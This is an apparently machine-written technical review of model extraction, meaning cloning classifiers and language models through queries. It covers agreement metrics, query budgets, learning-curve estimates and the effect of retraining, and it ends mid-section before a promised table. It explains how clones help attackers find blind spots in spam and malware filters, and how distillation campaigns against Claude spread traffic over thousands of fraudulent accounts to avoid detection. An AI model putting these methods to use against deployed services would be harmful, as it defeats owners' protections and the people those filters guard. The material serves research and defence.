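# Model extraction: clone accuracy, query budgets and the effect of retraining

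## What model extraction is and why queries are counted

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by using its answers. The copier cannot see the model's code, parameters or training data, and can only send inputs and read the outputs. With enough queries, the copier can often train a second model that behaves much like the first. The deployed model is called the target and the copy is called the clone. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) list "surrogate", "knockoff", "student" and "copycat" as other names for the clone, and prefer the term "model stealing" for the practice.

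The usual target is a classifier, a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label an email as spam or legitimate, or a program as malware or harmless. The function receives each input as a list of features, which are measurable properties such as the words an email contains. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. It labels an email as spam when w·x > T, where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and T the threshold. The inputs for which w·x = T form the decision boundary, the surface that separates the classes. A neural network also has a decision boundary, but it can bend and fold in ways that a linear one cannot.

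Two classifiers with the same boundary give every input the same label, even if they work differently inside. A copier may not need to match the boundary exactly. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) shows a target's boundary as a straight line through a scatter of points, and beside it a slightly different line that leaves every point on the same side, so the two models can't be told apart on those points. A third line corrects four of the target's mistakes, which makes it more accurate than the target but a less faithful copy.

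Many owners let strangers use a classifier without giving them a copy. A prediction service does this by putting the model behind a web interface, where a customer sends an input and receives a prediction. Each such exchange is a query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell these services, typically for a fee per query. Queries can also be made without a commercial service. In the spam experiments in *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), a query was a message to a test account behind the filter, and the answer was whether the filter blocked it.

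### Making a clone

The copier gathers inputs, sends them to the target, records the answers, trains a model on the pairs, and tests that model on inputs kept out of the training. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran this procedure in 180 configurations against each of three image classifiers. The inputs were the target's own training pictures, other pictures of the same kinds of object, or pictures from an image generator. The researchers sent the target between 1,000 and 45,000 pictures, recorded only the class it returned for each, and trained the clone on those answers. They then compared the clone and the target on 10,000 other pictures. Agreement is the share of those pictures to which both models gave the same label.

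The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on where its inputs come from. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates data-based extraction from data-free extraction. In data-based extraction, the copier has the target's training data or a stand-in for it. In data-free extraction, the copier has neither and must synthesise inputs, using the target's answers to improve each new batch. Data-free attacks have usually taken millions of queries. In 2025 experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues got a comparable result with about a hundredth as many, fewer than the number of pictures in the target's training set.

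Some inputs are also more informative than others. Almost any rough clone will label blatant spam correctly, so sending such a message to the target wastes a query. The standard remedy is active learning, in which the attacker trains a rough clone on a first batch, finds the inputs it classifies with the least confidence, sends those to the target, and trains again. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, split their queries evenly over several such rounds and did clearly better than with inputs chosen at random.

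The final test also uses queries, because the copier needs the target's answers on the held-back inputs, but it can reuse those answers for every later attempt. The result may be misleading, because the copier tests on whatever inputs are available, and these may not resemble the target's normal traffic. Oliynyk and colleagues found that copiers tended to overestimate their success when their data were simpler than the target's, and to underestimate it when their data were more complex.

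### Labels and scores

A target model may return only a hard label, which names the class. It may also return a score for that class, such as "spam, 0.93", or a score for every class. With two classes, a hard label gives the copier at most one bit of information, which is the side of the boundary the input fell on. A score also indicates how far the input is from the boundary.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier that returns scores, shows how much more a score reveals than a label. Its score is σ(w·x + β), where β is a constant that acts as the threshold and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The copier can invert σ to recover the value of w·x + β, which gives a linear equation in the unknowns w and β. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries determine them all. A hard label for the same input gives only an inequality, because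 it shows only whether w·x + β is above zero. For the two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, scores allowed a perfect copy after 41 queries on average. With labels alone, it took 827 queries on average, about twenty times as many, to produce a clone that agreed with the target on over 99% of test inputs. Scores for all classes help further, because each query then supplies one equation per class.

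Few deployed models are this simple, and no such system of equations exists for a large neural network, but scores still help the copier more than labels do. Among the 44 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed in 2025, scores produced a better clone in every one that compared the two. Hiding the scores therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that extraction from labels alone can still succeed with a larger query budget.

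Some services return explanations as well as scores, such as a list of the features that weighed most in a decision. Explanations give an attacker more information, and they also complicate the counting of queries. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, points out that a single request for an explanation can set off many evaluations of the model inside the service, so a study should state whether it counts requests or evaluations. In a recent parallel from language models, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested copies trained on Claude's full written reasoning and copies trained on summaries of it. On a benchmark of programming tasks, the copies trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report.

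### Why queries are scarce

The query budget is the number of inputs the copier can send to the target. For classifiers, price is often the weakest limit on this number, though it is the most obvious one. Tramèr and colleagues reported that in 2016 Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 predictions and Amazon $0.10. Response time matters little more than price. Their longest extraction from a live service took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes.

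Limits that the owner sets deliberately are more restrictive. VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files against many malware scanners, allows users of its free interface 500 requests a day and four a minute, according to its *Public vs Premium API*. It also forbids them to open extra accounts to get round these limits. Paying customers' limits depend on their licence. The table below applies Google's old minimum price and VirusTotal's free limit to query counts from the research. No single service combined the two, so the figures only indicate scale.

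| Queries | What they correspond to | Cost at $0.50 per 1,000 | Days at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Simple two-class model, scores visible (Tramèr and colleagues) | $0.02 | under 1 |
| 827 | Similar models, labels only (Tramèr and colleagues) | $0.41 | 2 |
| 45,000 | Largest budget in the 2025 image experiments (Oliynyk and colleagues) | $22.50 | 90 |
| 119,000 | Median search against one type of spam filter (Lowd and Meek) | $59.50 | 238 |
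| 1,000,000 | Lower end of the "millions" in older data-free attacks | $500 | 2,000 |

A million queries would cost less than a laptop but take five and a half years. A copier therefore has good reason to look for a faster route, such as a paid licence or a large number of accounts, but risks being noticed. Owners can log queries, look for odd patterns and block or slow down suspicious users, though how well this works is disputed. Defences that alter the answers given to copiers usually assume that a copier's inputs look less like the target's training data than an ordinary customer's do. *T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarking models, describes the difficulty of telling copiers from customers in practice as a serious limit on such defences.

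Copiers also spread their traffic across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI laboratories, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a simple cap on each account could easily miss. Detection has since improved, and by October the company was banning some accounts within two hours of their first attempt, 许 reported. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that this reduced the harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent.

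Because queries are limited, an agreement figure means little without the number of queries used to reach it. A clone that reaches 95% agreement after 1,000 queries is a very different threat from one that needs ten million. *SoK* recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries. It does not rank methods from different papers, because those papers tend to change the inputs, the form of the answers and the design of the clone all at once.

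### Security classifiers

Security classifiers, such as spam filters, malware scanners, fraud detectors and network intrusion detectors, try to detect people who want to avoid detection. Unlike the animals in a photo-sorting task, these people may change their behavior to fool the classifier. As early as 2005, Lowd and Meek noted that spammers padded their messages with unrelated sentences typical of legitimate email.

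A filter trained on last year's spam meets different spam this year, which is one form of what researchers call concept drift. The owner collects fresh examples and retrains the filter. Each update moves the decision boundary somewhat, so a clone made earlier is a copy of a model that no longer runs, even if the owner wasn't thinking of copiers when scheduling the update.

The motive for copying also differs here. Someone who clones a commercial image classifier may want to stop paying for it, but someone who clones a malware scanner more often wants help attacking the original. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide to the threat, describes stolen models as "training ranges" where attackers look for weaknesses before they turn to the original. Queries to the clone are free, and the target's owner never sees them. This is why Tramèr and colleagues regard secrecy as critical to the usefulness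 of models that detect spam or fraud.

### From spam filters to language models

Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an adversary needs to find a message that a spam filter lets through with as few changes as possible, rather than how many it takes to clone the filter in the present sense. They tested two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. Searching a dictionary of 23,000 words took a median of 119,000 queries for one filter and 261,000 for the other. With lists of only 1,000 words, the median fell to between 9,000 and 25,000. Partial knowledge of the filter was enough, and it was the shorter list that reduced the number of queries, since 1,000 random words took slightly fewer than the 1,000 most common ones.

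Little followed for a decade. Most of the literature dates from 2016 onwards, according to a 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues. In 2016, Tramèr's group showed that it could copy whole decision trees and logistic regressions from the live services of BigML and Amazon. The copies matched the targets, which the group had set up in its own accounts, on every input tested. Most later work on neural networks improved the method of training a clone on the target's answers. A smaller line of work tried to calculate a network's internal weights. Its recent results from hard labels alone are striking but small in scale. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports over 98% label agreement on random inputs for networks with four and six hidden layers, each 16 units wide.

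The largest campaigns now target language models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) since at least late 2024. Distillation, which means training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one, is also an ordinary technique that laboratories use on their own models. The copiers used the same loop as in other extraction attacks, but they wanted a capable model and had little reason to care whether it reproduced Claude's mistakes. Figures from these campaigns are therefore a poor guide to the extraction of a malware scanner, whose mistakes may be exactly what the copier is looking for.

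Zhao and colleagues conclude that current theoretical frameworks cannot quantify how vulnerable a model is to extraction under a given set of constraints. A classifier's owner therefore needs to estimate three things by measurement: how close a clone must be to serve its purpose, how many queries it takes to get that close, and how long the clone stays useful once the target changes. Lowd and Meek had already raised the third question in their closing pages: "Will the knowledge to defeat a classifier today be of any use tomorrow?"

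Clone accuracy, query budgets and retraining depend on one another. Suppose an owner retrains a filter every 30 days and allows each user 500 queries a day. A copier with one account can then collect at most 15,000 answers from each version. That may or may not be enough, depending on how closely the clone must match the filter. The copier may also be able to use answers from the previous version, depending on how far retraining moved the filter's decision boundary.

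## Choosing how close the clone must be

How close a clone must be depends on its purpose. A clone that replaces a paid service has to give correct answers, while one used to study the target has to make errors on the same inputs as the target, which is usually harder. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) based three definitions on this difference in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, and researchers still use them.

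### Accuracy, agreement and equivalence

Let f(x) be the label that the target gives to an input x, g(x) the clone's label, and y the true label.

- Task accuracy is the probability that g(x) = y, for inputs typical of the task that the target performs.
- Agreement is the probability that g(x) = f(x), for inputs from any source the copier cares about. Most papers call it fidelity.
- Functional equivalence means that g(x) = f(x) for every possible x. A single exception, however bizarre the input, is enough to break it.

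Agreement between the clone and the original model is defined only for a specified set of inputs. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) define it over a chosen reference set.

Jagielski and colleagues rank task accuracy as the easiest goal, because the clone doesn't have to match the target's mistakes. They rule out copying the target's parameters exactly, a stricter goal than equivalence, for many neural networks. In a common type of network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker can't tell the two versions apart by querying them.

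When the target makes mistakes, a clone can't be both fully accurate and in full agreement with it. Suppose a spam filter labels 90 of 100 test emails correctly, and two people each build a clone of it.

| | Clone 1 | Clone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the target's 90 right answers | 88 | 89 |
| Matches among the target's 10 mistakes | 9 | 1 |
| Agreement | 97% | 90% |
| Task accuracy | 89% | 98% |

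With only two classes, a clone that disagrees with the target's wrong answer must give the right one, so clone 2 corrects nine of the target's mistakes. That makes clone 2 a better spam filter than the target, but clone 1 is far more useful for finding out which spam the target misses.

Oliynyk and colleagues found the same conflict in their 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One target classified 93.61% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. Its clone classified 96.67% correctly but agreed with the target on only 93.50%. The target made 639 mistakes. The clone repeated 135 of them, corrected 452 and gave a different wrong answer on the other 52. The clone had an advantage because it began as a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public picture collection, while the target was trained from scratch.

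A clone's agreement with its target tends not to exceed the target's own accuracy, but it can. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, it never did when clone and target had the same design, and they conclude that the target's accuracy limits agreement. However, one of their clones with a different design reached 91.95% agreement with a target that was 91.76% accurate, and Jagielski and colleagues measured 93.4% agreement on a task where accuracy was about 90%.

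### What each purpose needs

Someone who wants to stop paying for a service needs a clone with better task accuracy on their own inputs than they could reach without the target. Jagielski and colleagues cloned an image classifier that had been trained on a billion Instagram pictures and was 84.2% accurate on ImageNet. Their best clone, trained on the target's answers to a tenth of the ImageNet training pictures, reached 64.5%. The same training method with ImageNet's own labels reached 62.5%. They counted the two-point gain as a success, although the clone was still almost 20 points less accurate than the target.

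A replacement may also treat individual people differently from the original, even when the overall figures are similar. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) cloned a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They then made sets of 5,000 variants of the clone by switching off small random parts of the network. Agreement with the target stayed close to 96%, and no variant differed from the reference model on more than about 4% of the images. Yet between 30% and 74% of the images, depending on the set, received conflicting answers from the variants. One differing answer among the 5,000 was enough to count as a conflict, so that range sounds worse than it is. Still, 96% agreement doesn't determine which patients get a different answer. On US census data, variants with similar agreement also differed in how evenly they treated Black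 and white people.

Someone looking for the target's blind spots needs a clone that makes the same mistakes. The CIFAR-10 clone repeated 21% of its target's mistakes, so its overall agreement of 93.5% would badly mislead its maker. The matching clones of Oliynyk and colleagues' two other targets repeated 44% and 51%.

A clone used to prepare an evasion attack must agree with the target classifier on altered inputs. Researchers often measure this with the transfer rate, the share of inputs built to fool the clone that also fool the target. Agreement on ordinary inputs predicts the transfer rate poorly. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) copied a handwritten-digit classifier by several methods. Two of the clones agreed with the target on 96.1% and 98.4% of ordinary test digits. The researchers then altered digits so that the clone would mistake each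 one for a particular other digit. The target made the same mistake in 11.4% of cases with the first clone and 50.3% with the second.

Transfer rates from different papers are hard to compare. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found no metric that all of them reported. In the 12 papers whose transfer tests they compared, the largest permitted change to a picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger changes generally transfer more easily.

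Functional equivalence matters to someone who wants to study the target's internal calculations, for example to find out whether they reveal attributes of the input unrelated to its task. Ordinary test inputs can't establish equivalence. *SoK* points out that a test on natural inputs can miss whole branches of a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a sequence of questions. Some researchers therefore add inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) used 3,000 of these alongside an ordinary test set and reports perfect agreement for some tree-based models. Anything similar is rarely possible for large neural networks.

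### A case where a rough clone was enough

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the target's training data. If the target returns only hard labels, the direct method is to alter the record repeatedly to see how much change it takes to switch the label. In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) put the number of queries a leading version of this method needs at about 10,000 per record. They instead trained a clone and tested the records on it, which required no further queries to the target however many records they tested.

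The table shows their results on three standard data sets. AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the AUC of the same test run on the target itself.

| Data set | Queries | Agreement | AUC with clone | AUC with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1,000 | 47.4% | 0.590 | 0.892 |
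| Location | 10,000 | 76.9% | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| Location | 100,000 | 91.3% | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Purchase | 100,000 | 72.7% | 0.715 | 0.873 |
| Purchase | 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Texas Hospital | 100,000 | 78.0% | 0.716 | 0.842 |
| Texas Hospital | 1,000,000 | 88.6% | 0.811 | 0.842 |

On the Location data, a clone that disagreed with the target on almost a quarter of inputs still captured about 86% of the target's margin over guessing. Building it took 10,000 queries, as many as testing one record directly. The budgets of a million queries are also small only compared with testing many records directly, since they would be enough to test 100 records, or 1% of those targets' training data. An attacker interested in only a few people would do better to test their records directly.

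The other two data sets required closer clones. Oksuz and colleagues say that the leak became meaningful there only above 85% agreement. But they measured no clone between 78% and 88.6% on either data set, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that gap. The threshold also doesn't carry over from one data set to another. At almost the same agreement, the AUC was 0.836 on Location and 0.716 on Texas Hospital. The researchers credit the better Purchase result to 100,000 queries in their text, but their table and curves show that it took a million.

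All three targets were also unusually likely to reveal information about their training records. Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overtrained them, to nearly 100% accuracy on the training data and only 54% to 66% on new data. A better-trained target would probably reveal less, whether attacked directly or through a clone.

### Working out one agreement from two others

An owner often knows two agreement figures and needs a third. Suppose A, B and C are three sets of labels for the same inputs, where A and B agree on a share a of the inputs, and B and C agree on a share v.

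When A and C give an input different labels, B can't match both, so it must disagree with at least one of them. By the triangle inequality, A and C therefore disagree on at most (1 − a) + (1 − v) of the inputs, which means they agree on at least a + v − 1.

The same rule also gives an upper limit. A and B disagree on 1 − a, which can't exceed the disagreement between A and C plus the disagreement between B and C. So A and C disagree on at least (1 − a) − (1 − v), which is v − a. Starting from B and C instead gives a − v. Whichever of these is positive applies, and the two limits together are:

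a + v − 1 ≤ agreement of A and C ≤ 1 − |a − v|

Task accuracy is agreement with the true labels, so those labels can serve as one of the three sets. The upper limit then means that the difference between two classifiers' error rates can never exceed their disagreement. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) defines both quantities.

If a clone agrees with its target on 90% of inputs and the target is 90% accurate, the clone's accuracy is between 80% and 100%. It is 80% if every disagreement falls on an input the target got right, and 100% if every disagreement corrects one of the target's mistakes. The same calculation puts the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy between 87.1% and 99.9%, and its actual accuracy was 96.67%.

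A copier can also use the rule to work out in advance how closely the clone must agree with the target. To guarantee an accuracy of r from a target with accuracy t, the agreement must be at least 1 + r − t. For example, if the target is 95% accurate and the copier needs 85%, then 90% agreement is enough. A clone with lower agreement may also reach 85% accuracy, but this isn't guaranteed.

Suppose the owner retrains the target, and the clone agreed with the old version on 95% of inputs. If the version agreement, the share of inputs that both versions label alike, is 90%, the clone agrees with the new version on 85% to 95% of inputs. The width of this range is twice the smaller of the two known disagreements, here 5%, so the estimate is precise if one pair agrees very closely, even if the other pair does not. The calculation holds only if both starting figures come from the same inputs.

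### How much agreement comes from copying

Two accurate classifiers agree most of the time because both are usually right. If two-class classifiers with accuracies p and q make mistakes independently, they agree on pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the inputs. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on vision models, calculates that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of cases. With more classes the figure is slightly lower, because two wrong answers may differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) accounts for this by dividing the second term by the number of possible wrong answers.

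Both papers then rescale the result as (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). A score of 0 means the agreement is what the two accuracies alone would produce, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. For the CIFAR-10 clone, the expected agreement is 90.5% and the observed agreement is 93.5%, so the score is about 0.31.

Even this probably overstates the copier's success. Models trained separately tend to make mistakes on the same blurred or unusual pictures, so their mistakes aren't fully independent. A more reliable baseline is a model trained on the same task without the target. Jagielski and colleagues had one in their ImageNet experiment, where one measure of agreement used each model's five top choices. On that measure, a network trained only on public labels agreed with the target 95.11% of the time. A network of the same design, trained on the target's scores for all 1.3 million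 pictures, agreed 96.24% of the time, so more than a million queries raised agreement by about one percentage point.

### Agreement depends on the test inputs

A clone can improve on one kind of input without improving on another. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) copied commercial services that recognise emotions in photographs of faces. Against Amazon's service they used MixMatch, a training method that also learns from pictures the target has not labelled. As they raised the budget from 256 to 2,048 queries, the clone's agreement with the service on ordinary photographs rose from 49.7% to 62.3%. Adversarial agreement, measured on photographs altered slightly to mislead a model, fell from 16.6% to 15.7%.

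That fall is no larger than the variation between their runs, so it is safest to conclude only that adversarial agreement did not improve. Their comparison with plain training gives firmer evidence. At 2,048 queries, a clone trained without MixMatch had lower ordinary agreement (59.7%) but higher adversarial agreement (18.6%) than one trained with it. Liang and colleagues suggest that MixMatch, which blends training examples, smooths the clone's decision boundary, so the clone misses the sharp bends in the target's boundary.

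Other experiments show similar gaps, though not always in the same direction.

| Task | Ordinary inputs | Altered inputs | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures (Jagielski and colleagues) | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Emotions in faces, 2,048 queries with MixMatch (Liang and colleagues) | 62.3% | 15.7% | not measured |
| Handwritten digits (Moshruba and Parsa) | 96.1% | not measured | 60.0% |
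| CIFAR-10 photographs (Moshruba and Parsa) | 24.4% | not measured | 65.4% |

Moshruba and Parsa used the same attack for digits and photographs. It started with only ten real pictures per class and altered them to make the rest, which was enough for digits but not for photographs. The photograph (CIFAR-10) clone still matched the target on almost two thirds of random inputs, which look like television static. A classifier may put most static into one or two classes, and a clone can learn to do the same without learning to recognise anything. High agreement on random inputs is therefore weak evidence that a clone will be useful, and low agreement may not matter to someone who only wants to sort ordinary photographs.

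### Estimating agreement from a sample

Nobody can test every input, so measured agreement is an estimate. If the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs that matter, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the agreement and n is the number of test queries. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true agreement.

At 90% agreement, 100 test queries give a standard error of 3 points, so the true figure is probably between 84% and 96%. With 900 queries, the standard error falls to 1 point and the range narrows to 88% to 92%. For a copier limited to 500 queries a day, the larger test takes almost two days' worth of queries. An owner checking a clone can query the target freely, so has no reason to use a small sample.

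The formula doesn't work when the clone matches the target on every test input, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A common rule of thumb for this case is that the true disagreement rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A clone that matches the target on all of 300 test inputs could still differ on up to about 1% of inputs, and with 3,000 test inputs the limit falls to about 0.1%. The limit never reaches zero, so sampling alone can't prove functional equivalence, however large the sample.

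The sample can be much smaller when only some of the test inputs matter. A target that is 90% accurate makes about 90 mistakes on 900 inputs. If the clone repeats half of them, the standard error on that share is about 5 percentage points. The tester also needs the true labels to identify the mistakes. Rare classes, such as malware among ordinary files, leave a small sample too.

An agreement estimate with a small standard error can also be misleading if the test inputs differ from those the clone will be used on. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a clone on images from an image generator and tested it on 5,000 more generated images. The clone agreed with the target on 97.5% of them, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, but on real photographs agreement was 74.0%.

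Some targets may give different answers to the same query, which limits how closely a clone can match them. Moshruba and Parsa also copied one such target, a spiking neural network, which turns each input into random pulses. On random inputs, their digit-reading version gave its most frequent answer to each input only 63.6% of the time, and no clone can be expected to do better than that. The clone's 37.8% agreement was therefore about 59% of what was possible, almost the same as the 60.0% that the same attack achieved against a conventional network. Sending some inputs to the target several times shows whether this correction is needed.

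## Estimating how many queries a given agreement costs

A clone's agreement with its target usually rises fast over the first few hundred queries and then slows down. A plot of agreement against the number of queries is called a learning curve. Over much of its length, the curve roughly follows a power law:

d = c × n^(−b)

Here d is the disagreement (the share of inputs that the clone and target label differently) and n is the number of queries. The constants b and c depend on the task, the inputs and the training method. When b is 0.5, halving the disagreement takes four times as many queries. A copier who reaches 80% agreement with 1,000 queries therefore needs 4,000 for 90%, 16,000 for 95% and 64,000 for 97.5%. Each percentage point of agreement takes an average of 300 more queries between 80% and 90%, and 19,200 more between 95% and 97.5%.

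Rare inputs are one reason for this shape. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) models a learner that meets one kind of situation at a time and handles each kind correctly after meeting it once. The error after n trials is the chance that the next situation is of a kind not yet met, which is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all kinds, where p is how often each kind occurs. If all kinds are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, it follows a power law, because the learner soon meets the common kinds but takes much longer to meet the rest. A kind that makes up 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of not having appeared after 100 random queries, and one that makes up 0.1% has the same chance after 1,000.

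Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation, whereas a real clone that has seen one fake pharmacy advert will probably recognise the next. But his main conclusion is that the curve's shape depends more on the mix of inputs than on the learner, which matters for anyone borrowing a curve from a research paper.

The power law also covers only the middle of the curve. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) describes an earlier region where a model has too little data to do better than the best blind guess. *How much data do you need?* (2024) describes an "irreducible error region" at the other end, where problems such as mislabelled examples stop further progress. Clones also have a ceiling, which depends partly on the target's accuracy.

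### What theory guarantees

Learning theory offers sample-size bounds, which are numbers of queries that always suffice under certain conditions. The simplest bound is for passive learning, where the copier draws inputs at random. Suppose the copier picks the clone from a list of N candidate models, one of which matches the target perfectly. A candidate that disagrees with the target on more than a share ε of inputs has at most a (1 − ε)^n chance of matching all n answers, and this is less than e^(−εn). The list holds at most N such candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is below N × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for n gives:

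n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

After that many queries, any candidate that fits all the answers agrees with the target on at least 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. Cutting the disagreement to a tenth requires ten times as many queries, so b is 1.

If no candidate clone matches the target perfectly, the number of queries grows as 1/ε², where ε is the gap between the chosen clone and the best candidate. The exponent b is then 0.5. According to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), most earlier theoretical work arrives at one of these two exponents. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) shows that even a very simple model can produce any positive exponent, so other values are possible.

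Both bounds assume that the queries come from the same source as the inputs on which agreement will matter, and that the target answers consistently. Even then, the bounds are usually far too high to serve as forecasts. For a model with 1,000 weights stored in 8 bits each, ln N is about 5,545, so 90% agreement with 95% confidence takes about 55,500 queries. For a network with 21 million weights, the same formula gives more than a billion, but in 2025 experiments Oliynyk and colleagues trained a clone of that size to 90.5% agreement with 10,000 queries. The bound is so high because it has to hold for the hardest target on the list, and real targets are much easier.

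In theory, active learning can require far fewer queries than random sampling. Suppose a classifier sorts inputs by a single number between 0 and 1 and switches class at an unknown threshold. If inputs are spread evenly over that range, a copier needs about 370 random queries to be 95% sure of disagreeing with the classifier on at most 1% of inputs. It needs only seven if it always queries the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold.

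For linear classifiers with many features and sufficiently smooth input distributions, the number of queries grows roughly with the number of features times ln(1/ε) rather than 1/ε. This advantage requires stricter conditions: the clone must be able to match the target exactly, the answers must be free of noise, and the copier must be able to find or make inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. When no candidate matches the target exactly, most of the advantage disappears at high agreement.

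### Fitting a curve to measurements

Measured curves give more realistic figures than the bounds. Jagielski and colleagues cloned two image classifiers that returned scores, a 95.75% accurate one trained on CIFAR-10 and a 97.36% accurate one trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The copier had each target's training pictures but not their labels.

In plain training, the clone learned only from pictures the target had labelled. With MixMatch, it also predicted labels for the remaining pictures and trained on those predictions, an approach called semi-supervised learning.

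| Agreement | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| SVHN, plain | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.6% |

On both tasks, MixMatch with 250 queries beat plain training with 4,000, sixteen times as many. The copier still needed tens of thousands of suitable pictures to train on.

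Two points are enough to fit a power law. If the disagreement is d₁ after n₁ queries and d₂ after n₂, then:

b = ln(d₁/d₂) / ln(n₂/n₁)

and the number of queries for some other disagreement d is:

n = n₂ × (d₂/d)^(1/b)

For plain training on CIFAR-10, disagreement fell from 26.0% at 1,000 queries to 12.6% at 4,000, so b is about 0.52. Reaching 90% agreement would take 4,000 × (12.6/10)^(1/0.52), or about 6,300 queries. With MixMatch, the curve passes 90% at about 450 queries. The table extends the plain-training curve and compares this fit with one through all three points.

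| Agreement wanted | Plain queries, last two points | Plain queries, all three points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,300 | 6,900 |
| 95% | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 520,000 | 940,000 |

These figures are only illustrations. The two fits almost agree at 90%, just beyond the data, but differ by nearly a factor of two at 99%. The slope also changed within the measured range, from about 0.42 over the first fourfold increase in queries to 0.52 over the second. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reports a CIFAR-10 curve of ordinary test error that also seemed to depart from a power law.

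Small measurement errors can also change the estimate a lot. If a copier measured the 87.4% on only 500 test inputs, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way. Even with the 1,000-query figure held fixed, the estimate would then range from about 3,800 to 13,300 queries for 90% agreement, and from about 95,000 to nearly 7 million for 99%.

The attacker may also run out of inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the half-million estimate assumes ten times as many pictures, all equally useful. The formula also gives absurd answers when agreement is near a ceiling. MixMatch gained almost nothing on SVHN between 1,000 and 4,000 queries, and extending that line to 99% agreement gives about 500 billion queries. The method had probably just stopped improving.

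The longer curves of Oliynyk and colleagues allow a test of this kind of forecast. They cloned three CIFAR-10 targets from hard labels, using the same kind of images as the target's and a clone of the same design. The table fits a power law to their results at 1,000 and 10,000 queries and compares its forecast for 45,000 queries with the measured result. SimpleNet is a small image network, and ResNet-34 is a larger one.

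| Target | At 1,000 | At 10,000 | Forecast for 45,000 | Measured at 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 50.4% | 79.9% | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 78.7% | 90.5% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 81.8% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 96.8% |

Every forecast is within two points of the measured agreement, but the same fits are much worse at predicting how many queries are needed to reach a given agreement. For the agreement that each of the three clones reached with 45,000 queries, the fits predict about 69,000, 29,000 and 81,000 queries. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small error in agreement becomes a large error in queries. Estimates of the agreement that a given number of queries will produce are therefore more trustworthy than estimates of the number of queries needed for a given agreement.

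### Curves from commercial services

Laboratory targets may be easier to copy than commercial ones. Liang and colleagues measured curves for several emotion-recognition services. The two in the table, Microsoft and Amazon, both returned scores, but the researchers used a different set of photographs for each, so the columns are not a fair comparison of the two services.

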